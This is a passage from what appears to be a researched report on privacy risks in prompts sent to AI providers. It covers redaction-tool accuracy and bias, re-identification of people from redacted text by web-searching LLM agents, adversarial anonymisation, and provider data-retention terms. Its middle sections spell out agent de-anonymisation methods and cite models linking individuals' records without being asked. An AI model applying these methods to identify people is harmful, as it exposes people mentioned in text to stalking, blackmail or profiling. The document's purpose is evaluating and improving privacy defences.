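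The scoring was very strict, however. A value counted as protected only if the system labelled its type correctly and drew a box that closely matched the correct one. The overlap between the two boxes had to be at least 75% of the total area they covered, so a name completely hidden by a box twice the proper size would still count as leaked. Ignoring the type labels made little difference, but the box requirement mattered a great deal. With GPT-5.5, which could crop and zoom in on the page, 99% of the remaining leaks were values it had at least partly covered.

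The study therefore doesn't show how many values a reader could still see, but it does measure OCR errors. Amazon's Textract failed to read 14.6% of the critical values correctly, and the average page had between eight and nine critical values. Even a text detector that works well on clean text can't reliably mark a value that the OCR has garbled.

### Removing too much

Redacting everything would prevent leaks but leave the model with nothing useful. Over-redaction can be severe in mathematics tutoring because the conversations are full of numbers. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MathEd-PII from 1,000 real sessions that an American tutoring platform had redacted with Presidio and some rules of its own.

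The platform's software redacted something in 4,648 messages, and 65% of those messages had at least one wrong redaction. For example, it redacted the decimals in the answer to 9351 ÷ 7 as a driving licence number. Over 99% of its driving licence redactions were wrong. Passages dense with mathematics made up 37% of the text but contained more than half of all the wrong redactions.

Presidio also missed personal data in 201 messages, including 159 with names. Whether it found a name sometimes depended on capital letters and punctuation, which people often leave out when typing to chatbots. It found the name in "hey Olivia" but missed it in "hey olivia", and found the name in "Hi Alex," but missed it when the comma was left out.

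The platform could not share the original text, so Zhou and colleagues had a language model judge each redaction from the surrounding messages. They checked a sample of its judgments and revised its instructions until it judged most of the errors correctly. They then replaced the real personal data with invented data and compared detectors on the resulting text.

Presidio found 75% of the personal data, but only 25% of what it marked was personal. It wrongly marked 3,386 items as dates, mostly fractions and other arithmetic. When told whether each message was about mathematics, Gemini 3 Pro found 76% of the personal data, and 89% of what it marked was personal. It wrongly marked 16 items as dates, and it scored almost the same without being told the subject. Both tools missed about a quarter of the personal data, but Gemini left much more of the mathematics intact. The comparison may favour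 language models, because one also helped create the correct answers.

### Whose data detectors miss

Redaction tools protect some people less well than others. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, put names from different groups into customer service messages and ran three redaction systems on them. Error rates were highest for names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) found similar gaps in redaction software for medical records, where the share of names caught varied with the name's popularity and the race associated with it. Differences by gender were smaller, and the tools did as well or better on women's names.

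These systems are several years old, and the gap was not inevitable, since the tool with the highest recall in the medical study also had fairly small differences between groups. But OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter's trouble with uncommon names may also affect some groups more than others. A hospital that tests its redaction only on names like Ruth Calloway could miss a much higher leak rate for some patients.

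Recall also varies by language. When a clue came before the value, OpenAI measured recall of 96% in English but between 72% and 82% in 11 other languages, including Turkish, Arabic and Mandarin. The gap may be narrower, because elsewhere the model card gives 86% for what appears to be the same English test.

Uppala reports that on general text from encyclopaedias, Privacy Filter's F1 for people's names was 0.40 in English and below 0.04 in Ukrainian and Persian. These low scores don't necessarily mean that the filter would miss a patient's name, because such text mostly names public figures, whom the filter is designed to leave visible. The Cyrillic alphabet alone can't explain the Ukrainian result, because the filter found 96% of the numbers and 74% of the names, addresses and organisations in Beskorovainyi's Russian documents, which use the same alphabet. Anyone who redacts text in these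 languages needs to test the filter on their own material.

### How defenders of redaction reply

Developers of redaction tools accept that default settings miss some personal data, and they recommend adapting the tool to the text. A small amount of local data can help a lot. The extra training that raised Privacy Filter's precision on legal and medical questions also raised its recall from 80% to 96%. Uppala trained another open model, XLM-RoBERTa, on labelled examples of personal data. It overtook the version of Privacy Filter without extra training after about 500 examples in English, and after only 100 in French, German or Spanish. On medical questions it needed about 1,000 and was then barely ahead. In each case the training and test examples came from the same collection, so gains on an organisation's less uniform text could be smaller.

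An organisation can also describe what it considers sensitive instead of labelling examples. *ASIRF* (Priyadarshini and Ghanem, 2026) gives small language models a searchable list of definitions, with a few dozen for each field. The model works out what the text is about, looks up the relevant definitions and marks whatever matches. To cover a new field, the organisation only has to add definitions.

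Priyadarshini and Ghanem tested their system with ten models on eight datasets, and it had higher recall than Privacy Filter in 68 of the 80 combinations. On financial text, the best model found 80% of the sensitive values and Privacy Filter found 27%. The comparison favors their system in two ways. They counted a combination as a win if either of two versions of the system did better, and they generated five of the datasets themselves and wrote definitions to match them. The system also removed more harmless text, with a precision of 51% on the financial data, compared with 68% for Privacy Filter. It is also much slower, taking about five seconds per text with one typical model.

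Another answer is to use several detectors and remove anything that any of them marks. If two detectors each have 95% recall and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25% of values. The chance that a 26-value document leaks at least one value then drops from 74% to about 6%. In practice, the benefit is smaller because detectors often miss the same things, such as initials and lower-case names. Their false alarms also add up. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) tested a layered system that runs entirely on local machines and redacts tutoring conversations. In all 12,806 cases where the system found a value, it covered the whole value. Presidio and spaCy left part of the value visible in about 2% of the values they found, usually a harmless "Mr." but once the last seven digits of a phone number.

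Yashwant and colleagues advise teams to build a small labelled test set that resembles their own prompts, and to use it to measure both leaks and lost business terms before every change to the software. This would immediately reveal a problem like the missing reference names, but not unusual cases that the set doesn't include.

Human review can catch some of the personal data that redaction misses. Careful reviewers seem to agree on what should be removed. When Vijaya Kumar and colleagues had two annotators mark the same 50 pages, their agreement was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The officer could check his redacted letter in a few seconds, but nobody is likely to check a 40-page contract that closely before every question about it. An AI agent sends its prompts without waiting for anyone to review them.

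Defenders of redaction can also point out that a document that leaks some personal data may still have most of it removed. On the British documents, GLiNER Guard missed an average of about two values out of 26. At that rate, a thief who copied a discharge summary from a provider's logs would get about two personal details instead of all of them.

How much that helps depends on which two remain. A stranger can do little with an invoice number, but a surname left in a discharge summary links the patient to everything else on the page, including the diagnosis, which most detectors don't remove. Recall counts both misses equally, which is the objection behind RAT-Bench. GLiNER Guard also often missed names, leaving them in 328 of the 1,000 British documents.

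## Whether a redacted prompt still identifies someone

A prompt without names or numbers can still identify someone if its description fits only one person and a reader can work out who that is. Even a detector that caught every direct identifier would leave such a description in place. AI agents that search the web have made such identification much easier. In one recent test, the best agents named almost half of the people in interviews built from public profiles. Researchers confirmed far fewer matches in ordinary material, identifying people in 3.4% of 1,250 real interviews and one person in a selection of 30 ChatGPT conversations. Redaction hides little about the account holder, whom the provider already knows, but it can better protect other people mentioned in the text.

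### How a job, a town and an illness narrow the field

Without her name, birth date and phone number, the officer's prompt still describes Dr Calloway as a woman, the only paediatric cardiologist in Harrowmere, and on sick leave after cancer treatment. Suppose Britain has 200 paediatric cardiologists, 80 of them women (both figures are invented). Her job and the word "her" narrow the candidates from the whole population to 80, and the town narrows them to one. Hospital websites list their consultants, so anyone can find her name.

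A quasi-identifier such as her illness only helps a reader who can check it against other information. Perhaps only one of the 80 has just had cancer treatment, in which case her job and illness also describe a single person. But no public list shows which doctors have cancer, so a stranger who didn't know the town would still have 80 names, while a colleague who had heard about the treatment could identify her.

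A few everyday details can be enough to identify someone. Krčo and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's estimate from 2000 that a ZIP code (the American postcode), a date of birth and a gender single out 87% of Americans. A rough calculation shows why. If ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, there are about 58,400 combinations of birth date and gender. In a ZIP code with 8,000 residents, the chance that a given resident's combination is unique is (1 − 1/58,400)⁷⁹⁹⁹, or about 87%. With 30,000 residents, it is about 60%.

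### Inferring facts and finding a name

Attribute inference means deducing a fact that the text does not state. Someone who writes that he has Monday off for carnival and takes the tram to work probably lives in or near Cologne. Re-identification means finding the person's name. To do this, an agent collects the stated and inferred facts, looks for public pages about people who match, and checks each candidate against the remaining details.

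Identifying a person and inferring facts about them can each happen without the other. Finding Dr Calloway takes no inference, because the letter states her job and town. A company could infer from a user's questions that the user is probably pregnant, then show her adverts for prams, without learning her name.

The argument that language models make such inference a privacy threat goes back to *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which showed that models could deduce personal attributes from Reddit profiles. The models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but they have lowered the cost of identifying someone this way, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

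### What anonymised chat histories reveal

Zaman and Garimella tested whether Llama 3.3, an open model, could guess people's country, gender and age bracket from their ChatGPT histories. The 1,057 users were in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and their histories came from the 1.24 million messages in which the researchers had counted personal disclosures. The researchers first removed messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then had the model guess from the remaining messages and compared its guesses with the users' survey answers. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

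| Fact | Always guessing the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket (four options) | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The same model had selected the messages to remove, so its predictions were based on text it had classified as safe. When it predicted country or gender correctly, the prediction had usually settled within the first 5% of the donor's history, or about 50 messages, given the average of roughly 1,100 per donor. Age took much longer, typically 70% of the history.

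Place names may have raised the country score. The paper's introduction describes removing named entities, but according to its methods section, the researchers used named-entity recognition only to count disclosures, and only in English text. Some clues would survive any redaction. For example, Brazilian users wrote in Portuguese, which no detector would mark as personal data.

Many of the guesses relied on stereotypes. The model tended to classify users who asked technical questions as men and users who wrote fluent English as American. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, recognised only about half of the Pakistani users as Pakistani, and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Wrong guesses can do harm too, for example if a company uses them to decide who sees a job advert.

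These results are strong evidence that redacted histories reveal traits, but not evidence that they reveal names. India has more than 100 million men aged 25 to 34, so a guess about someone's country, gender and age can identify them only when combined with something rarer, such as an unusual job.

### How much risk redaction tools leave

RAT-Bench, a benchmark by Krčo and colleagues, measures how much such combinations narrow down who a person could be. They took 100 records from US census data, added invented names and contact details, and had GPT-4.1 write a medical consultation, a meeting or a chatbot conversation about each person. Each text contained one direct identifier and five indirect ones, such as occupation, state, race or date of birth. After a tool redacted each text, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the missing facts.

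The texts came in three versions. The first stated the details plainly. The second used slang, odd formatting or partial masking. The third had no direct identifier and only hinted at the indirect details. This table shows the share of people the researchers counted as re-identified.

| Tool | Stated plainly | Stated in unusual ways | Only hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
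| GLiNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, told to remove personal data | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Azure (Microsoft's paid service) | 22% | 33% | 21% |

When the text stated details plainly, most tools removed the direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from the indirect ones. Azure's figures are low, but it also removed a lot of harmless text. The last column shows that hints identified only a third of people even without redaction, but most tools barely lowered that risk.

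In a separate test, Krčo and colleagues left out direct identifiers. The risk after redaction rose with the number of indirect details in the original text, reaching 60% for Presidio with nine details. A long document or conversation is therefore riskier than a short one, even if the tool handles each detail equally well.

These percentages are too high to apply to the average person. The researchers chose only people whose five details had a more than 90% chance of singling them out in the US population. They also estimated identifiability from census statistics and did not try to find anyone. Someone who knows that a text describes a 41-year-old divorced Inuit welder in Vermont may be sure that only one such person exists but still have no way to learn his name.

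### What agents with web search can find

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents can take that further step, starting with two older cases in which researchers and journalists had put names to supposedly anonymous data. In the Netflix case, the task was to match a few known film ratings to one of 1,000 anonymous viewing records. Given two ratings, with some of the scores and dates altered, GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original hand-built method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time.

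The other case involved search histories that AOL released in 2006. The researchers chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or niche interests, and gave them to an agent with web access. For ten of them, the agent named someone and the researchers could confirm the name from public evidence.

They then turned to interviews that Anthropic had published with names and other identifying details redacted, in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work. From the scientists' interviews, the agent produced six names that the researchers could corroborate. It usually matched the description of a method to a published paper, then used the interviewee's role in the project to choose among its authors. In one case the interviewee had described a research philosophy in almost the same words as on a public profile.

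The most relevant test for prompts used 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from the researchers' own group, which had at most 12 members. GPT-5 selected 30 conversations with private content, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths. An agent read all 30 together and correctly named one person. It used a rough location and an employer to find a broad group of candidates, then a role and a research topic to narrow the group to one field. Details about publications left a few people, and only one public career history matched the dates of events in the chats.

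Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group of people. Just one of the 30 led to a name, even though GPT-5 had picked them for their private content. The rate may be even lower for the general public, because researchers have unusually detailed public records. The sample is too small to support an estimate.

Ko and colleagues also found that a model can link someone's records without being asked to. They gave models two small tables with exactly one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate to 7% and lowered its success at the task from 97% to 92%. Neat tables are easier to match than prompts, but the result matters for any company that uses AI to analyse stored conversations.

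*AgentDoxx* reports a larger test in which the researchers knew every right answer. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to their own web pages. A model used facts from those pages to write a fictional interview with each person, and the researchers removed the names of people and other direct identifiers. They then tested whether 15 model configurations, most of which could search the web but not see results from that forum, could identify each person. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews.

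Blocking web access would not have stopped the attack. Three models with downloadable weights named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. The agents' confidence ratings were also a good guide to which names were right. For six of the configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high confidence. An attacker could therefore discard most wrong names without knowing the truth.

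The researchers next ran Presidio on 143 of the interviews in which at least one configuration had identified the person. It changed only 0.42% of the characters, since few names remained to remove. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. People were still identifiable from ordinary wording, such as a role mentioned alongside a project and a period of years.

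The people in *AgentDoxx* were easy targets because the interviews came from the same public pages that an agent could find. *AgentDoxx* also reports an attack on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, which produced 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic can check those matches against a list of participants, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. Still, 3.4% is a better guide than 48% to the risk for someone who talks about work but doesn't have a large public profile.

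### Account holders and third parties

If the hospital officer replaces his own name at the foot of the letter with "[PERSON_2]", the provider can still identify him from his login, payment details and earlier chats. Removing his name protects him only from readers who get the text without the account record, such as an outside contractor or someone who steals a gateway's logs.

A user may be identifiable even if the service withholds his name. Using more than 175,000 real conversations, Pham and colleagues carried out an attack that matched anonymous chats to the most similar identified ones. They correctly matched at least one anonymous conversation for 50% to 75% of people using coding agents, and for at most about 10% of people using a general chatbot.

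The coding figure comes from only about 30 users, who often return to the same project. At these settings, the method also wrongly matched at least one conversation for up to 10% of people who had no earlier history. A match on one conversation does not expose all of a user's others. But removing names and evening out the writing style made almost no difference, probably because people return to the same subjects. The officer could therefore still be recognisable as someone who writes about hospital rotas, even after changing every name in his prompts.

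Dr Calloway has no account, so removing her name protects her more than it would protect an account holder. Nobody can then find the letter by searching a stolen log for "Calloway", and if the prompt also leaves out her specialty and town, a stranger has no details to look her up by.

The sender's account details can reveal some of what redaction removed. Suppose the officer deletes the town but writes "our only paediatric cardiologist". The work email address on his account names the hospital, so the provider still has enough information to find the cardiologist. Redaction therefore protects third parties better against a reader who sees only the text than against one who also has the sender's details.

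A model can also infer many facts about third parties after their names are removed. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested anonymisation tools on 144 court judgments and 151 invented online texts, counting how many facts a model could still infer about each person. In the court judgments, one tool masked 99.7% of direct identifiers but protected only 33% of the personal facts from inference. Some of these facts, such as sex or nationality, don't identify anyone on their own. But court judgments, like email threads pasted into a chatbot, contain a lot of information about people who never chose to appear in them.

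### Who would try, and what it would cost

As defenders of redaction argue, a provider's staff have little reason to investigate Dr Calloway, or probably nearly anyone else named in stored prompts. A provider can identify its own customers without such an attack, and it gains little from identifying the people they mention. Attribute inference is more useful to it, since a company that sells advertising can use a person's probable age or income without knowing their name.

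The argument is weaker for someone who obtains the text by theft or through a court case. A blackmailer might look for conversations about affairs or addictions and try to put names to them. An abusive former partner or an opponent in a lawsuit would already have a name and would look for text that fits it. Starting with a name is often easier. In Ko and colleagues' tests with pairs of tables, two of the three models succeeded more often when told whom to look for than when they had to find any match, and the third did equally well either way.

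The cost of identifying people no longer protects them much. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile their AI agent investigated, work that could take a human investigator hours. They tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed names and identifying links, the agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), at a cost of $1.50 to $6 for each person found. Of the names it gave, 90% were right.

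Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easy to find, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. The agent also had summaries of everything they had posted. On Anthropic's interviews, it named nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and the researchers judged two other names to be wrong. If each attempt cost the same but succeeded only 3.4% of the time, the rate in the test on all the interviews, each name would cost roughly $30 to $120. That is too much for a thief who wants to name everyone in a leak of a million prompts, but very little for someone who plans to extort money or has one target.

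Most single prompts contain much less information than the texts in these studies. In the general chatbot data that Pham and colleagues used, the median conversation contained 45 words from the user. The interviewees in *AgentDoxx* each gave about 800 words in response to questions about their work. Even a very capable agent usually can't identify anyone from a request to shorten an email or explain a recipe.

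A chat history can be more identifying than a single prompt because every conversation can add a detail. In the ChatGPT test, the agent identified the only person it traced by combining clues from several places and checking them against dates. Redaction tools normally process each prompt separately, so they can leave in a town in March, a job in May and an illness in June without detecting that the same account now contains all three.

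The sceptics' case is therefore strong for a short, isolated prompt and weak for a long history or a pasted document. Dr Calloway's letter is an exception, because only a few words are enough to identify her. Few people have her job, and the public can look up who does. The same would be true of a head teacher, a mayor or the only vet in a village.

### Rewriting text against a simulated attacker

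The main technical defence is adversarial anonymisation, which Staab and colleagues proposed in later work. One language model acts as the attacker, which tries to infer facts about the person from the text and lists the words it relied on. Another model rewrites those words, and the attacker tries again. The loop ends when the attacker can no longer infer anything or after a set number of rounds. In the officer's letter, the attacker would flag "the only paediatric cardiologist in Harrowmere", and the rewriter might change it to "a specialist at our hospital".

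The result depends heavily on which facts the attacker looks for. When Krčo and colleagues gave it the exact list of identifiers used in their benchmark, only 2% of people remained identifiable when the original text stated the details plainly. The figure rose to 44% with a random third of that list and 56% with the general list that Presidio uses, which is worse than running Presidio itself. A hospital rarely knows in advance which details will matter in a prompt.

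*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* presents AURA, a system that makes a separate list of risky details for each text. A model with web search first looks for details that could expose the person. The usual loop of attacking and rewriting the text then shows which phrases are risky. AURA writes several alternatives for those phrases, leaves the rest unchanged, and picks the version that reveals the least. If two versions are equally safe, it picks the one that keeps more useful content.

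The researchers tested the rewriting method on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an agent had already traced to one person or a small group. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees from the rewritten text. The last column shows how many links a reader could still recover between a fact about someone's background and something they said.

| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Links kept |
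|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Earlier adversarial anonymiser | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA with its own list | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Word-level differential privacy (ε = 10) | 0 | 0% |

AURA was safer and more useful than the earlier anonymiser. It kept at least 96% of the facts about what interviewees said and did, so most of the loss came from facts about who they were. That suits a researcher who wants to publish interviews, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice may need the details that AURA blurs. Changing "paediatric cardiologist" to "specialist" would take nothing from the officer's letter, but with the same change, a question about who could cover Dr Calloway's clinics would no longer make sense.

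Replacing true details with plausible false ones makes people harder to identify. In *AgentDoxx*, this cut average accuracy from 75% to 34%, although several models detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person. But a false diagnosis or job in a prompt could lead to the wrong advice.

Many of these systems have a more basic problem when used to protect prompts, because they send the original text to a hosted model. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Look Twice before You Leap* that the strongest anonymisers work this way. AURA can rewrite text with local models, but in the tests a model with web search read the original interview first. Even a local model would reveal something if it searched the web for "paediatric cardiologist Harrowmere".

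Duan and colleagues therefore ran the whole loop on small local models, one of which needs only about 4 GB of graphics memory. The existing method rewrote far too much when run on a small model, because the attacker model kept reporting clues that weren't there. The researchers added a step in which the model checks each supposed clue before changing the text. On invented Reddit conversations, the attacker's success at guessing personal facts fell from 44% to 21%, while the text scored 0.88 out of 1 for readability, meaning and accuracy. Without the check, success fell slightly further, to 19%, but the text scored only 0.73.

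In a human review, the check accepted 95% of the real clues, but only 58% of the clues it accepted were real. The larger gap in the evidence is that the study's attacker could not search the web. Even if attackers guess age or location correctly less often, an agent with web search may still find the person through an unusual project.

Most adversarial anonymisers also protect only one person, usually the author. When Oh and colleagues used one on court judgments, it protected 47% of the facts about the applicant but only 36% of those about everyone in the document. Telling GPT-4.1 to redact all personal data protected 67%. In short online posts, the anonymiser protected the group better than the author, perhaps because changing a phrase such as "married life with Lisa" hides both people. In the officer's letter, an author-focused tool would protect the officer instead of Dr Calloway.

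None of these rewriting systems is guaranteed to withstand better attackers. On the 143 interviews in *AgentDoxx*, before any extra masking, GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) with web search named 42% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Some of that difference may be due to model size rather than age, but a prompt that is safe from today's agents may not be safe from those of 2028 if a copy still exists.

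## What providers keep and who has gained access to it

A prompt can be attacked in 2028 only if a copy still exists, which depends largely on the type of account that sent it. OpenAI normally deletes its abuse-monitoring logs of API prompts within 30 days, and some companies can arrange for a provider to store no prompts, known as zero data retention (ZDR). Consumer chatbots often keep conversations for much longer, and their users cannot get ZDR. Outsiders have obtained stored prompts through court orders, shared links and badly secured databases. In one copyright case, American judges ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations and then 88 million more logs.

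### Retention terms compared

The first three rows of this table are consumer chatbots. The rest are services that organisations use or build on.

| Service | What the provider stores by default | Who may read it | Can the customer have nothing stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chats until the user deletes them, and usually for some weeks after | Authorised staff and contractors | No |
| Claude | Chats, for a period that depends on the user's training setting | Staff, mainly for chats that users share as feedback or that may break the rules | No |
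| Gemini | Chats, including up to three years for any that a reviewer has seen | Google's reviewers and outside contractors | No |
| OpenAI's API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, plus whatever a feature saves | Staff, unless the customer has stricter terms | Yes, with approval |
| Claude's Fable and Mythos models, for organisations | Prompts and answers for at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers, mainly for flagged text | Only some customers, for a limited time |
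| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model | Some AWS staff and, for a few models, the model's maker | Yes, but this blocks models that require storage |
| Microsoft Foundry | Samples of prompts, if the company suspects misuse | Other AI models first, then employees | Some customers |

Anthropic and OpenAI train on business customers' prompts only with permission. In 2025, Anthropic extended storage to five years for consumers who let it train on their chats.

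In 2025, Google did not train on prompts from developers who paid for its Gemini API. Outside Europe, it could train on prompts from the free tier and have people read them. So patients using a clinic's booking assistant could have had less protection if its developer had not yet started paying.

DeepSeek's privacy policy of February 2025 allowed the Chinese provider to train on prompts and to keep personal data on servers in China for as long as necessary, with no fixed limit. Those terms applied to DeepSeek's own service. A company that downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it elsewhere does not send DeepSeek any prompts.

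Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to many companies' models and lets customers choose a retention mode. Under "none", Amazon writes no prompts to permanent storage. Under "default", it follows each model's own rule and may keep text for safety checks, but it does not pass the text to the model's maker. A third mode allows Amazon to share the text with the maker if the model requires it.

A developer can also switch off storage for a single request, but AWS warns that this does not guarantee zero retention. For some models, AWS still keeps a copy for safety review, and the customer cannot retrieve it. A project's mode overrides the account's, so even if the hospital chose "none" for its whole account, one developer could still turn on sharing for the project that drafts staff letters. To prevent this, an administrator has to write a separate policy.

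AWS and Anthropic have given different accounts of where text sent to the most capable Claude models goes. In its June 2026 documentation, AWS describes sharing prompts and answers with Anthropic for up to 30 days. Anthropic's more recent *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that text retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. The arrangement may have changed in between. A hospital that has to tell patients which companies hold their records would need AWS to confirm the current arrangement.

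### What zero data retention leaves out

ZDR covers the text that a provider processes to answer a request. Many features save text for later use, and ZDR does not stop them. These are some of the features and exceptions that OpenAI lists for its API:

| What the customer does | What can remain, even under ZDR |
|---|---|
| Saves a conversation to resume later | The conversation, until the customer deletes it |
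| Uploads files or builds a searchable document store | The documents, until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Submits many requests as one batch | Data from the batch, until the customer deletes it |
| Sends an image that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material | The image, for manual review |
| Lets the model call another company's tool | Whatever that company decides to keep |

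Suppose the hospital has ZDR and its HR application uploads staff records for the model to search. OpenAI does not store the request for a letter to Dr Calloway, but it does store her absence record until someone at the hospital deletes it or it expires.

OpenAI also offers a milder setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse-monitoring logs except in rare cases involving images and files. Other features can still store them. The Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces, saves each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off. Under ZDR, OpenAI turns this storage off automatically. An organisation that confuses the two settings could unknowingly leave a month of answers in storage.

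OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR on a model from particular customers, after telling them in writing. It may then keep their text in encrypted logs on its own systems, which people may not read unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep text that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. A hospital that has promised its patients that no AI company will store their records could break that promise if it kept using the model after OpenAI withdrew ZDR.

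ZDR also mainly covers APIs and coding tools. Anthropic applies its standard retention to the Claude chat window, even for organisations on its Enterprise plan. An employer may therefore have negotiated ZDR for its software while its staff use a chatbot that stores what they type.

Even with zero data retention (ZDR), a customer cannot inspect the provider's servers to check that none of its data remains. Some engineers prefer sealed hardware to contracts partly for this reason.

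### The dispute over 30-day storage

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that prompts to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, be stored for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. The rule applied whether customers bought the models from Anthropic or through a cloud company. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

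Customers could keep ZDR for Anthropic's earlier models and use the new models only in a separate workspace with storage turned on. The hospital could have written code with Fable 5 in one workspace and drafted staff letters with an older model in another.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to catch misuse that is visible only across many requests. In August, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security researcher might ask either question, but the two together could be preparation for an attack.

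A thief using a customer's stolen password or API key is also hard to detect, because each request may look ordinary on its own. The provider has to compare the requests with the customer's usual behaviour. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use stolen business credentials. This monitoring can also protect the people named in prompts, since a thief with the hospital's key might be able to retrieve its stored files.

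The safety argument supports keeping prompts for some time but does not establish how long. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had called for storage "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why this should be 30 days. Anthropic also did not say how long a period its new monitoring system would examine at once, and an attacker who spread requests over a longer period might escape notice.

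Customers had practical objections as well as concerns about who would read the text. If Anthropic stored their data, they had to treat the company as another trusted data vendor. A bank would have to notify its own customers, amend contracts, and satisfy internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive data. In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

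On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR while looking for misuse across related requests. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its own system for monitoring prompts in storage that the customer controls. Until that system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use ZDR with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called this a big win for customers who had pushed back against the June policy.

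### Where the copies go under the new systems

Both systems still depend on stored text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). In his view, zero data retention (ZDR) shifts the work of investigating incidents to the customer.

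OpenAI's system stores only the exchanges that a safety classifier or a sampling rule selects, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective based on OpenAI's technical guide. The system encrypts each selected prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where the record is but no copy of the text.

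Anthropic's system appears to store more, since *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions no such selection. The system's alerts to customers, called "Safety Cases", contain no prompts or answers. The customer's security team reads the flagged text in the customer's own storage and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

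Under Anthropic's system, the hospital would probably have a copy of the officer's letter in its monitoring storage for some time. OpenAI's system would create a copy only if the letter triggered a classifier, which is unlikely, or was part of the sample. In both cases, the hospital would have to decide who could open the record, and it would be the obvious place for a lawyer to seek a copy.

Neither system was available to everyone by December 2026. OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI's November documentation lists Private Safety Processing as an option for customers with ZDR. To use it, customers have to set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements.

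Anthropic opened its system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Pogorelec reports that it works through Anthropic's developer platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. When customers use Claude through Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in that company's environment. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay for storage.

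The 30-day rule remains the default for Anthropic's most capable models. *Covered Models* lists six models subject to the rule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November. Anthropic still offers a temporary ZDR option for the Fable models but can change or withdraw it.

### The New York Times case

A court can order a provider to keep text that it would otherwise delete under its own terms. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, who wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. The order covered chats that users had deleted and API traffic without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with ZDR. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in late September 2025.

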